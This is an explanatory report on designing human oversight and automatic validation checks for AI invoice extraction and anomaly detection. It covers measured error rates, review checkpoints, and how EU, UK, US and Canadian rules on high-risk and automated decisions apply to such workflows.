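# Human oversight and output checks for AI in document processing and anomaly detection

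## How AI is used in document and anomaly workflows

AI document processing uses machine-learning models to turn invoices, insurance claims, application forms and similar documents into data that business software can use. Anomaly detection uses statistical or machine-learning methods to pick out transactions that differ from an expected pattern. A company can combine the two in software that reads an incoming invoice, compares it with the supplier's earlier ones, and either sends it on for payment or passes it to a person. Because the models make mistakes, companies add automatic checks and human oversight, in which people approve, supervise or recheck the output.

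Clerks used to do all of this by hand, and still do much of it. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that manual checking of the extracted data is the largest part of the cost of processing a document at most financial institutions. Jin and colleagues work at OCBC, a Singapore bank, and aim for straight-through processing, which means handling an item from start to finish without human review.

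### Three jobs

COSO, a committee of five accounting, finance and auditing associations, publishes a framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) sorts business uses of AI into eight types. Extraction, enrichment and anomaly detection matter most when a document is being processed for a decision.

Extraction turns the contents of a document into named fields. A field is one item of data, such as an invoice total or a bank account number. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, write the task as a function:

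$$(\text{document}, \text{schema}) \longmapsto (\text{structured data}, \text{evidence})$$

The schema lists the fields to extract, each with a name, a type and a plain-language description. One invoice schema works for every supplier, however different their invoices look. The evidence for each value is the page and position where it appears, and linking the value to that position is called grounding. If the document has no value for a field, the correct output is an explicit null.

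Enrichment adds information from past records to a case before anyone decides it. It combines the extracted fields with the company's own files on suppliers, purchase orders and earlier invoices to add the bank account on file, the order that the invoice seems to belong to, and the amount this supplier usually bills. Relying on past records can cause errors, though. COSO describes an accounting team whose software booked expected expenses from each supplier's invoice history. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the software did not detect the change and stopped booking the monthly expense. The team found the gap only in its month-end review.

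An anomaly detector compares a transaction with a pattern and outputs a score or a flag. A flag means that the record differs from the pattern, which does not by itself show error or fraud. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In another of COSO's examples, a system that searched for duplicate supplier records failed to match new suppliers entered in a local currency format.

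### Ten thousand invoices a month

An imaginary company receives 10,000 invoices a month. Its software extracts ten fields from each one: supplier name, supplier tax number, invoice number, invoice date, due date, purchase order number, net amount, tax, total and bank account number. If 3% of the 100,000 fields extracted each month are wrong, 3,000 errors enter the workflow.

Good systems have an error rate of roughly three percent on fairly easy material. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) reached an F1 score of 97.6% on synthetic Spanish electricity bills, using models that are now old. F1 combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of expected values that the system found, so it is close to accuracy but not the same. On documents of up to ten pages, the best of the 14 systems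 that Zhang and colleagues compared scored 96.6%. That system is their own company's product, and the best from anyone else scored 95.7%.

Messier invoices give much worse results. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) found that about 26% of the fields extracted from DocILE, a public collection of real business invoices, were wrong. Jin and colleagues used newer models and a strict matching rule, and counted only 52% to 54% of DocILE fields as correct. A rule like that counts an address with one missing word as an error, so part of the gap comes from the scoring. Still, a company that assumes a 3% error rate without measuring its own documents is probably being optimistic.

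Errors also cluster in particular fields. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested eleven systems on 750 synthetic bank cheques with four fields each. One commercial system scored 0.994 on amounts and 0.769 on dates. GPT-5 had the best overall F1 of the commercial systems, 0.928, but got all four fields right on only 41.7% of the cheques.

By the same arithmetic, if errors at the imaginary company were independent, the chance that an invoice has at least one would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. About 2,600 invoices a month would then contain a mistake. The number would be lower if errors were concentrated on bad scans, but it could not fall below 300 because each invoice has only ten fields.

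### One invoice from arrival to payment

Suppose one of these invoices is for 1,250.00, made up of 1,000.00 net and 250.00 tax. Before it is paid, it can go through a series of checkpoints, which are defined points in a workflow where an output must pass a test or receive approval before it moves on.

| Step | What happens | Possible checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The company stores the original file | Is the file readable, complete and new? |
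| Routing | Software identifies the document type and language, and translates if necessary | Is this a type of document that the system supports? |
| Extraction | A model returns the ten fields | Are all required fields present, and does each value appear on the page? Is the confidence score high enough? |
| Validation | Rules test formats and sums | Do net and tax add up to the total? |
| Enrichment | Software attaches supplier records, the purchase order and earlier invoices | Do the bank account and the order match the files? |
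| Anomaly detection | Software compares the invoice with past patterns | Does a flag call for investigation? |
| Posting | The invoice enters the accounts | Has a rule or a reviewer accepted every field? |
| Payment | The finance department releases the money | Has an authorised person approved the payment? |
| Afterwards | Staff compare paid invoices with the originals | Does a sample contain errors that everyone missed? |

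The confidence score in the third row is meant to show how likely an output is to be correct. The threshold is the score at which the handling of an output changes, for example from human review to automatic acceptance. Most of these checkpoints can be automated, though the law sometimes requires a person.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a stricter version of such a flow. Each document carries an explicit status, such as "extracted", "validated" or "human review", and the system logs every change of status. When a test fails or a step times out, the document goes to review or quarantine instead of automatic processing. Payments still need the company's ordinary approvals, regardless of what the extraction software has accepted. Lonkar did not test this proposal on a live system. Separating reading from paying is sensible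 anyway, because the software can correctly read an invoice that the company should not pay.

### Why a plausible wrong value is worse than a blank

Kumar argues that an unnoticed extraction error is more dangerous than a visibly missing value. If an invoice total is blank, the completeness check fails and the invoice stops until a person spends a minute reading the page and typing in the number, but a wrong total with two decimals and a currency sign passes the same check.

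A prompt that asks for the value of a named field puts a language model under what Kumar calls completion pressure, and the model returns something even if the page doesn't contain an answer. Zhang and colleagues describe invented values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms. These forms also repeat dates, amounts and identifiers in the same format, so the model can put a real value in the wrong field. One model that Jin and colleagues tested extracted a printout's time stamp as the issue date and reported 94% confidence in it.

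Patel and colleagues trained a model on cheques that all bore the year 2024, then gave it 400 cheques from a different source. The model returned the date 06/05/2024 for every cheque, and a format check would accept all 400 results.

Whether such an error is caught depends on the checks that follow. Lonkar's example of a costly misreading is 1,250.00, the total on the invoice above, read as 12,500.00. If the model misreads only the total, the addition rule catches the error because 1,000 and 250 do not add up to 12,500. If the model shifts the decimal point in all three amounts, the invoice passes because 10,000 and 2,500 do add up to 12,500. Matching the invoice against the purchase order might still catch the error, but without that check the company overpays by 11,250.

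The same mistake can instead cause a false flag. The anomaly detector compares 12,500 with the supplier's past bills of around 1,250, and an investigator opens a case on a supplier who did nothing unusual. That case does at least expose the misreading. A misread digit in the bank account number is worse because it looks like an attempt to divert the payment. A misread invoice number can have the opposite effect and make a duplicate look new, so the company pays twice and no flag appears. If nobody corrects a misread value, it enters the records that later invoices are compared with.

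Jin and colleagues conclude that a wrongly accepted value is a financial or compliance error, while sending a correct value to review only slightly reduces efficiency. That loss is small for one field, but at an assumed thirty seconds each, reviewing all 100,000 fields would take more than 800 hours a month, which makes full human review unattractive.

### Before, during and after

People can oversee the flow at different moments, and the moment determines what they can prevent.

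When a workflow requires approval before an action, an item waits until someone accepts it. COSO gives the example of software that matches accounting entries. The software posts a match automatically only if the match's score exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies, and it queues everything else for a reviewer. This can stop a wrong payment, but a reviewer has to spend time on each item in the queue.

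A person supervising a running system watches it as a whole, tracking the number of exceptions, the length of queues and any sudden shifts in scores. The supervisor can pause the system if necessary. This is useful when a large supplier changes its invoice layout and hundreds of extractions go wrong in a morning, but it will not reveal a single misread total.

No reviewer sees the items that the system accepts automatically, but checking a sample of them afterwards shows how often they are wrong. The check comes too late to stop any wrong payments in the sample, though the company may be able to recover the money. Jin and colleagues note that financial institutions already have to sample-check processed items, and that the results supply new correct answers for updating the system.

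The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person to an automated decision does not by itself improve outcomes, and reviewers do miss errors. But in a passage quoted in Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop*, it treats oversight of live systems as potentially the most consequential kind, because an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. That description fits both approval and live supervision.

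Everything above concerns a system in use. Before that, the company separately tests the model on documents that are new to it and have known answers. It may then run the model in shadow mode, as Lonkar recommends, so that the outputs trigger no action. These tests give an error rate, such as 3% of fields wrong, but they can't show which fields will be wrong next month. Only checks on individual outputs can help find those errors.

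The rate also applies only to documents like those in the test. Gómez and Sánchez describe an earlier study of the same electricity bills, in which an older machine-learning method had a precision of 91.9% on layouts included in its training data and 67.2% on new ones. COSO describes a legal team whose contract-reading tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes.

### Four measures

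Suppose 100 of the company's invoices contain 1,000 fields and 30 errors. The software accepts 800 fields without review, and 10 of those are wrong. Reviewers see the other 200 fields, which contain the remaining 20 errors, and find 15 of them. The anomaly detector flags 10 of the 100 invoices, and 2 of those have a real problem.

| Measure | Definition | In this illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of outputs accepted without human review | 800 of 1,000 = 80% |
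| Accepted error rate | Share of automatically accepted outputs that are wrong | 10 of 800 = 1.25% |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer detects | 15 of 20 = 75% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that turn out to be real problems | 2 of 10 = 20% |

If reviewers correct every error they detect, 15 of the 30 errors remain, because 10 never reached a reviewer and reviewers missed another 5. Over a month, 1,500 errors would remain.

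Technical papers call the accepted error rate selective risk. It is easy to confuse with the share of all errors that slip through, which here is 10 of 30, or a third. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports both figures for a rule that let a page skip full review only if every field scored at least 0.99. Of the 2,702 pages that skipped full review, 19 were wrong, or 0.7%. Those 19 were 2.8% of all wrong pages, and the other 97.2% went to full review.

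The measures also constrain one another, so they can be used to check published figures. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage on a test set where 73.3% of all fields were correct. If coverage means the share of all fields accepted, these numbers cannot all be right. Out of every 100 fields, 80 are accepted and only 73.3 are correct, so even a perfect ranking would give at most 91.6% accuracy (73.3 out of 80). Elsewhere Kumar attributes the 99.1% to the top band of confidence scores. That is possible, but it doesn't establish how much of the work the software could take over at that accuracy.

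## Deciding which steps need human review

The law partly determines where to put a person in the workflow. That decision is separate from coverage and the accepted error rate, which describe how an existing checkpoint performs. The rules depend mainly on what an organisation uses an output for, and much less on how accurate the software is. For example, a model that reads bank account numbers from invoices can become part of a heavily regulated system when a benefits office uses it to read applications.

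AI and data protection law require very little human review of ordinary invoices between companies. A company that pays those invoices has to write its own review policy, though it can borrow methods that regulators developed for riskier decisions.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a 2024 regulation on AI systems sold or used in the European Union. Its most demanding rules apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that need a safety assessment by an outside body. The others are systems for uses listed in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

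Much of the paperwork that affects individuals falls under essential services and benefits. In that area, the list includes software that public authorities use to decide who can have a benefit, software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness, and software that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance. Under employment, the list includes tools that filter job applications.

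The boundaries of the high-risk categories are not obvious, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates them with examples. An AI system that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement falls outside the benefits category, which covers only natural persons (human beings, not companies). The imaginary company's invoices are even further from the list, because paying a supplier is not a listed use, even if the supplier is a freelancer.

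Software that prices a health insurance policy is high-risk, but according to the Commission, software that checks the validity of claims under the same policy is not. A wrongly refused claim can harm a patient far more than a wrongly calculated premium, so an insurer should not treat the high-risk category as a measure of harm.

### The four exceptions

Some systems on the list can still escape the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) lets the provider, which is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, exempt a system that does at least one of the following:

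- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The reasoning is in Recital 53, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, which ai-act-law.eu reprints under the unofficial title *Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*. These systems do not affect the substance of a decision, so they pose little risk even in a sensitive area. The recital's examples of narrow procedural tasks could come from an invoice workflow: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and finding duplicates among many applications. Its examples of preparatory tasks include translation,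 indexing, and linking data to other sources, and such linking is a large part of enrichment.

Most anomaly detection does not fall under the third exception. In the recital's example, software compares the grades a teacher has already given with the teacher's usual pattern and points out inconsistencies. An anomaly detector in a claims or invoice workflow examines the claim or invoice itself rather than a human decision about it, usually before anyone has made one. The Commission accepts only a comparison made after the decision, and it expects the person who reviews a discrepancy to consider the original evidence along with the software's result.

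The Commission also reads the other exceptions narrowly, because they remove rules that protect fundamental rights. Software that files visa documents in fixed folders, converts scans into text and marks exact duplicates can qualify as a narrow procedural task. It stops qualifying if it ranks documents in a way that evaluates them, hides some of them, labels them "useful" or "less useful", or suggests a next step. The Commission also objects to attaching scores to input data. This objection concerns judgements about how much a piece of data should matter to the decision, so it is probably not meant to cover the confidence score on an extracted field. Read literally, however, it would, so a provider would do well to explain the difference in its file.

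For preparatory tasks, the dividing line runs between general information and an evaluation of the case. The Commission's examples from benefits administration show where it falls:

| What the software does | Position in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends which office should assess an application | Outside the listed use | It does not evaluate eligibility |
| Translates an application | Exempt | The translation is necessary but does not determine the result |
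| Answers a factual question, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It supplies existing facts, which the case handler reviews |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | The case handler must still review the relevant information in the reports |
| Answers a legal question about this applicant's case | High-risk | The answer materially influences the decision |
| Flags an application for possible irregularities or fraud | High-risk | The flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |

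By the same logic, software that attaches an applicant's three earlier claims to the file is probably exempt, but it probably loses the exemption if it adds a note that the claims look suspicious.

An organisation cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that would each be exempt. If several components together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system, and a component loses any exemption it would have had alone. For example, a benefits office's extraction tool could be exempt until the office connects it to software that scores applicants. A component can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not shape the decision.

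Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that the exceptions to high-risk classification could be narrower than many providers expect. That seems right for document processing. Plain extraction is fairly likely to qualify for an exception, but vendors rarely sell it alone.

### Profiling and fraud detection

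A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exceptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, economic situation or behaviour. The Commission does not count every classification as profiling. Sorting people by age need not be profiling, and a customs system that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and description is not profiling because it evaluates goods.

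A duplicate check can avoid profiling because it compares two documents, but a detector that predicts which claimants are likely to be dishonest can hardly avoid it. The profiling rule matters only for systems already on the Annex III list, so a detector does not become high-risk just because it learns a freelancer's billing habits.

A separate exception, found only in the entry on creditworthiness, covers systems that detect financial fraud. The Commission's typical example is a tool that finds forged identity documents, income statements or bank statements. The exception applies only if fraud detection is the tool's main purpose, but it then applies even when a lender later uses the tool's output in a credit assessment.

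The benefits entry has no exception for fraud detection. The same software for detecting forged income statements can therefore be outside the high-risk rules at a bank but subject to them at a benefits office that uses it to flag applications. The entry on life and health insurance has no fraud exception either, but it does not cover a fraud detector that is a distinct system.

### Why adding a reviewer does not change the classification

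According to the Commission, a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by requiring a person to approve every output. Classification depends on the system's purpose, which human review does not change. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

The reviewer's role can still serve as evidence that a task is only procedural or preparatory. The tool that summarises medical reports is exempt partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in those reports. But a busy case handler may read only the summary, and a summary that leaves out a diagnosis can then decide the case. This is probably the Commission's least convincing example. An agency that relies on it should at least check whether its staff open the reports.

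### The status of the guidelines and the dates

The Commission states in the general part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version had appeared by early December 2026.

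The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, partly because the technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late. One standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

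The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are in service before the duties start, until their design changes significantly. An insurer that launches a pricing model in November 2027 could run it unchanged for years without meeting the duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

Before launch, a provider that claims an exception must document the system's purpose, why the system is on the list, which exception applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. The EU shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept both duties. National authorities can ask for the document and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages organisations that buy an exempted system to look it up in the database.

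### What oversight of a high-risk system involves

Under the 2024 wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must make it possible for the people overseeing them to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and stop it. Overseers must also be free to disregard or reverse an output in any particular case. Providers are also expected to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

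If software that reads benefit applications showed only the extracted income and an "approve" button, the case handler would find it very hard to interpret or correct the output. The case handler also needs the source page, a way to change the value, and a way to take the case out of the automated flow.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Assigning oversight to a junior employee who has no power to overrule the software would not satisfy this duty, however well trained the employee is. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

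The Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, neither article requires a person to approve each output. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so for some uses it may be enough for a person to supervise the running system and be able to stop it. Whether a person must take part in an individual decision is a question for data protection law.

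The duty to train staff applies to AI systems of every risk level. Since July 2026, the European Union's amendment has required organisations to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among staff who use AI. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has no list of high-risk uses. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, and refusing an online loan application usually counts as similarly significant.

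The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

An organisation could try to stay outside Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice limited a related strategy in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA (case C-634/21), a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it had supplied a score but the bank had made the decision.

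The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice therefore held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would not have counted as making a decision.

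The judgment matters for any workflow in which a system produces a score and someone else acts on it. An anomaly score that only opens an investigation has little effect by itself. But if case handlers refuse nearly every application above a certain score, the scoring may itself amount to the decision.

The Court did not set a percentage. An organisation can start by checking its own records for how often staff depart from the score, but a low number is ambiguous. Suppose case handlers agree with the software in 98% of cases. They may be copying its answer, or they may be examining each file and finding that the software is usually right. The time they spend on a file and the reasons they write down help distinguish the two.

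### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026.

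Organisations can therefore automate more decisions than before, provided that they tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Automated decisions that use special category data, such as health information, are still generally prohibited unless they meet specific conditions. This restriction covers many insurance and sickness-benefit documents.

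The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the UK's data protection regulator. Its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, explains how to tell whether a decision falls under the new rules on automated decision-making (ADM). Lawyers' summaries give the main criteria. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because it happens before there is any individual decision to influence. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

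Workflow designers are most likely to miss the timing requirement in this test. Someone has to consider the individual case before the result is final. Checking a sample of last month's refusals can reveal a faulty model, but it does not count as meaningful human involvement in those refusals, and neither does a policy meeting that approves the cut-off score.

The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the final guidance was expected later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

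### Model risk at American banks

American bank regulators consider the problem in terms of the institution's finances. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced guidance from 2011. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers model risk, the possibility of harm from decisions that rely on a model's output.

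How much control a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can often measure it, for example by the size of a portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. Material models need more rigorous testing and oversight, while for immaterial ones it may be enough to identify them and watch for changes that would make them material.

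This method gives different results for the same invoice software depending on how a bank uses it. A model that sorts office-supply bills has little exposure. If the bank later uses it to decide which payments go through sanctions checks, its purpose has changed and the old approval should no longer count. The Federal Reserve notes that even an accurate model can carry high risk when someone misuses it.

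Two of the guidance's practices apply easily to other industries. "Effective challenge" means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get changes made. Many companies manage only the expertise, because the person who knows the system best is often the one who built it. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. For an anomaly detector, that could mean comparing its flags with what investigations found.

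The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking practices.

The guidance is also surprisingly narrow for modern document processing. The Federal Reserve excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, and it excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank ran the imaginary company's workflow, the guidance would not cover a language model that extracted the ten fields or the rule that adds net and tax, but it would normally cover a statistical anomaly detector between them. The bank's own governance practices have to cover the excluded steps, and a careful bank would probably apply the same tests to the language model because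 its misreadings feed into the detector.

### Published impact levels in Canada

Canada's federal government has a more explicit method, set out in the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive has been in effect since 2019 and covers systems that make administrative decisions or assist the officials who make them. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels, and the department must then publish the result.

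| Level | Expected impact | Duration and reversibility | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | High | Ongoing and difficult to reverse | People intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision |
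| IV | Very high | Permanent and irreversible | People intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision |

An outsider can look up a system's level and know whether a person has to make the final decision. However, much depends on the single threshold between levels II and III, and the department scores itself. Good safeguards reduce the score, so a system just above the threshold can drop to level II and lose the requirement for a human decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work. An organisation that copies the method should have someone outside the project check the answers.

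### Assigning the checks and their owners

The imaginary company can build its own tiers from four criteria, ranked by weight. The first is whether the output has a legal effect on a person, because that can make human involvement compulsory whatever the cost. Next are the consequence of an error and how easily someone can reverse it, which determine whether a check has to happen before the action or can wait until afterwards. The last is monthly volume, which mainly affects the form of the check.

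The table applies the criteria to three steps at the company and one at an imaginary public agency that refuses 300 benefit applications a month. The volumes and job titles are illustrative.

| | Sorting mail | Extracting bank details | Flagging an invoice | Refusing a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | An invoice reaches the wrong team and payment is late | Money goes to the wrong account | An honest supplier waits, or a fraudulent invoice gets through | A person loses income they are entitled to |
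| Reversibility | Easy: someone forwards the document | Poor once the money has left | Easy for a false flag, poor for a missed fraud | Slow: an appeal may take months |
| Monthly volume | 10,000 documents | 10,000 account numbers, 200 of them new or changed | 1,000 flags | 300 refusals |
| Legal effect on a person | None | Usually none, but the company still owes the supplier | None from the flag alone | Direct |
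| Human check | A sample afterwards | Approval before payment if the number differs from the supplier file | Investigation before anyone rejects the invoice | A case handler decides each case from the full file |
| Owner | Mailroom manager | Supplier records manager | Accounts payable manager | Head of benefit decisions |
| Escalation route | Accounts payable manager | Finance director, who can stop the payment | Head of fraud investigations, then the legal department | Senior case handler, then the legal department |

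The choice of check matters as much as the decision to have one, as the bank details show. If the software misreads 3% of account numbers, about 300 a month will wrongly differ from the supplier file, in addition to the 200 that are new or changed. A clerk can resolve a misreading in thirty seconds by looking at the page, but a real change needs a call to the supplier on the number already on file, which might take ten minutes. Together, these checks would take about 36 hours a month.

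Having a clerk compare all 10,000 account numbers with the invoices would take about 83 hours and would be less safe, because the comparison wouldn't detect a fraudulent invoice. If an invoice lists a fraudster's account number, the software can read it correctly and the clerk can confirm the reading, but the money will still go to the fraudster.

In the earlier illustration, the detector's precision was 20%, so about 800 of the 1,000 flagged invoices would have no real problem. A flag should therefore pause a payment briefly and never reject the invoice automatically. If a pause would make the payment late, the accounts payable manager has to decide whether to release it. The manager should not be the only person who sets the detector's sensitivity, because a department judged on fast payment has a reason to want fewer flags.

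The agency decides each refusal individually, even though this takes far more time per case. At half an hour each, 300 refusals a month take 150 hours. The agency could save time by letting software approve clear cases, but the Commission treats software that grants benefits as high-risk too, partly because the agency may later reclaim money it granted by mistake.

An owner should be a named employee who can change the threshold, add reviewers or switch the system off. A vendor cannot fill this role because it does not control the company's payments or answer to the people a decision affects. Each escalation route also needs a default for when nobody responds. A misdirected letter can go to a general queue, and a payment to an unconfirmed account should wait. An unresolved benefit application has to stay open, because refusing it automatically at the deadline would decide it without human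 review.

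## Automatic checks on extracted data

Before an invoice reaches any of these people, software can check the extracted values against one another, the page, the company's records, or a second model's reading. These checks detect contradictions, so they will miss a wrong value that agrees with everything it is compared with.

### Putting values into a common form

An invoice may give its total as "1.250,00 €" while the purchase order has "EUR 1,250.00". Software has to convert both to the same number format and currency code before comparing them. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for auditors that strips currency symbols and commas, fixes the number of decimals, and writes dates in year-month-day order. An auditor reviews any value that is missing, unreadable or different from the company's records.

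Converting numbers and dates to a standard format can introduce new errors. Jin and colleagues treat the last point or comma in a number as the decimal sign only if one or two digits follow it. That works for invoice totals with either decimal sign, but a unit price of 0.125 would become 125. Dates are harder, because 03/04/2026 is 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. The software needs to know the supplier's country, and it should keep the original text for reviewers to check.

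Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring the order of day, month and year and counting two dates as a match if they share any two of these components. For example, 3 April 2020 and 3 May 2020 would match. That may be tolerable for scoring a model on messy scans, but in a payment workflow the rule would accept a due date that is a month wrong.

### The rules in order

| Check | Rule | Error it catches | What happens on failure |
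|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Invoice number, date, currency and total are present | A value that the model skipped | The software extracts again, then a clerk reads the page |
| Format | Dates exist and tax numbers have the right length | A date of 31 June, or a letter O in a number | A clerk corrects the field from the page |
| Plausible range | The due date is not before the invoice date, and the total is below a set limit | A wrong year or a shifted decimal point | A clerk compares the value with the page; a manager approves a large total that is correct |
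| Arithmetic | Net plus tax equals the total | A misreading of one amount | A clerk checks all three amounts |
| Checksum | The account number passes its check-digit test | A misread digit | The software blocks payment until a clerk rereads the number |
| Duplicates | No earlier invoice has the same supplier and number | A second copy of an invoice | The company holds the newer copy and a clerk compares the two |
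| Supplier record | The tax number and bank account match the file | The wrong supplier, or a misread or changed account | A clerk rereads the page, then confirms any real change with the supplier |
| Order and receipt | Quantities and prices agree | A bill for goods that the company did not order or accept | The purchasing department settles the difference |

The OpenPeppol association publishes a standard for electronic invoices, which arrive as structured data instead of as a picture of a page. A company can also apply the standard's rules to scanned invoices. When an electronic invoice breaks a rule, the cause is usually an error in the supplier's software, but a scanned invoice may fail because the company's own software misread a correct invoice, so a clerk should look at the page before anyone complains to the supplier.

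Checks that seem obvious can reject valid invoices. OpenPeppol requires an invoice number, an issue date, a currency and at least one line, but it accepts a buyer's reference in place of a purchase order number and allows negative totals, which suppliers use to correct earlier invoices. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which proposes layered checks for business AI, tests whether the invoice date is before the due date. Taken literally, that test would reject an invoice due on the day it is issued.

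It is therefore sensible to try a new rule as a warning before letting it block anything. According to OpenPeppol's release notes, *Version 3.0.20-hotfix* (2026), a check-digit rule for Swedish organisation numbers started as a warning in May 2024. That November it became fatal, meaning that an invoice that breaks the rule fails validation.

Rules like these may find fewer errors than expected. Jin and colleagues found that such rules added little on three public document collections, because the wrong values were well-formed and no field had check digits. They expect the rules to be more useful on documents with bank account numbers.

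### Arithmetic and tolerances

The addition rule is an official requirement in electronic invoicing. OpenPeppol's rule *BR-CO-15* requires the total with value added tax (VAT) to equal the total without VAT plus the VAT amount. Its test rounds to cents, then checks that the two sides are exactly equal.

The rule applies only if the invoice gives a VAT amount. If a model enters the net 1,000.00 as the total and leaves the tax blank, the software cannot do the addition and should record the check as "not run" instead of "passed". The check also cannot detect swapped net and tax amounts, because 250 plus 1,000 is still 1,250.

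Multiplying the net amount by the tax rate catches the swap, provided the software handles mixed rates. In one of OpenPeppol's examples, 5,000 is taxable at 25% and 2,000 is exempt, so the tax is 1,250. Software that applied 25% to the full 7,000 would calculate 1,750 and stop a correct invoice.

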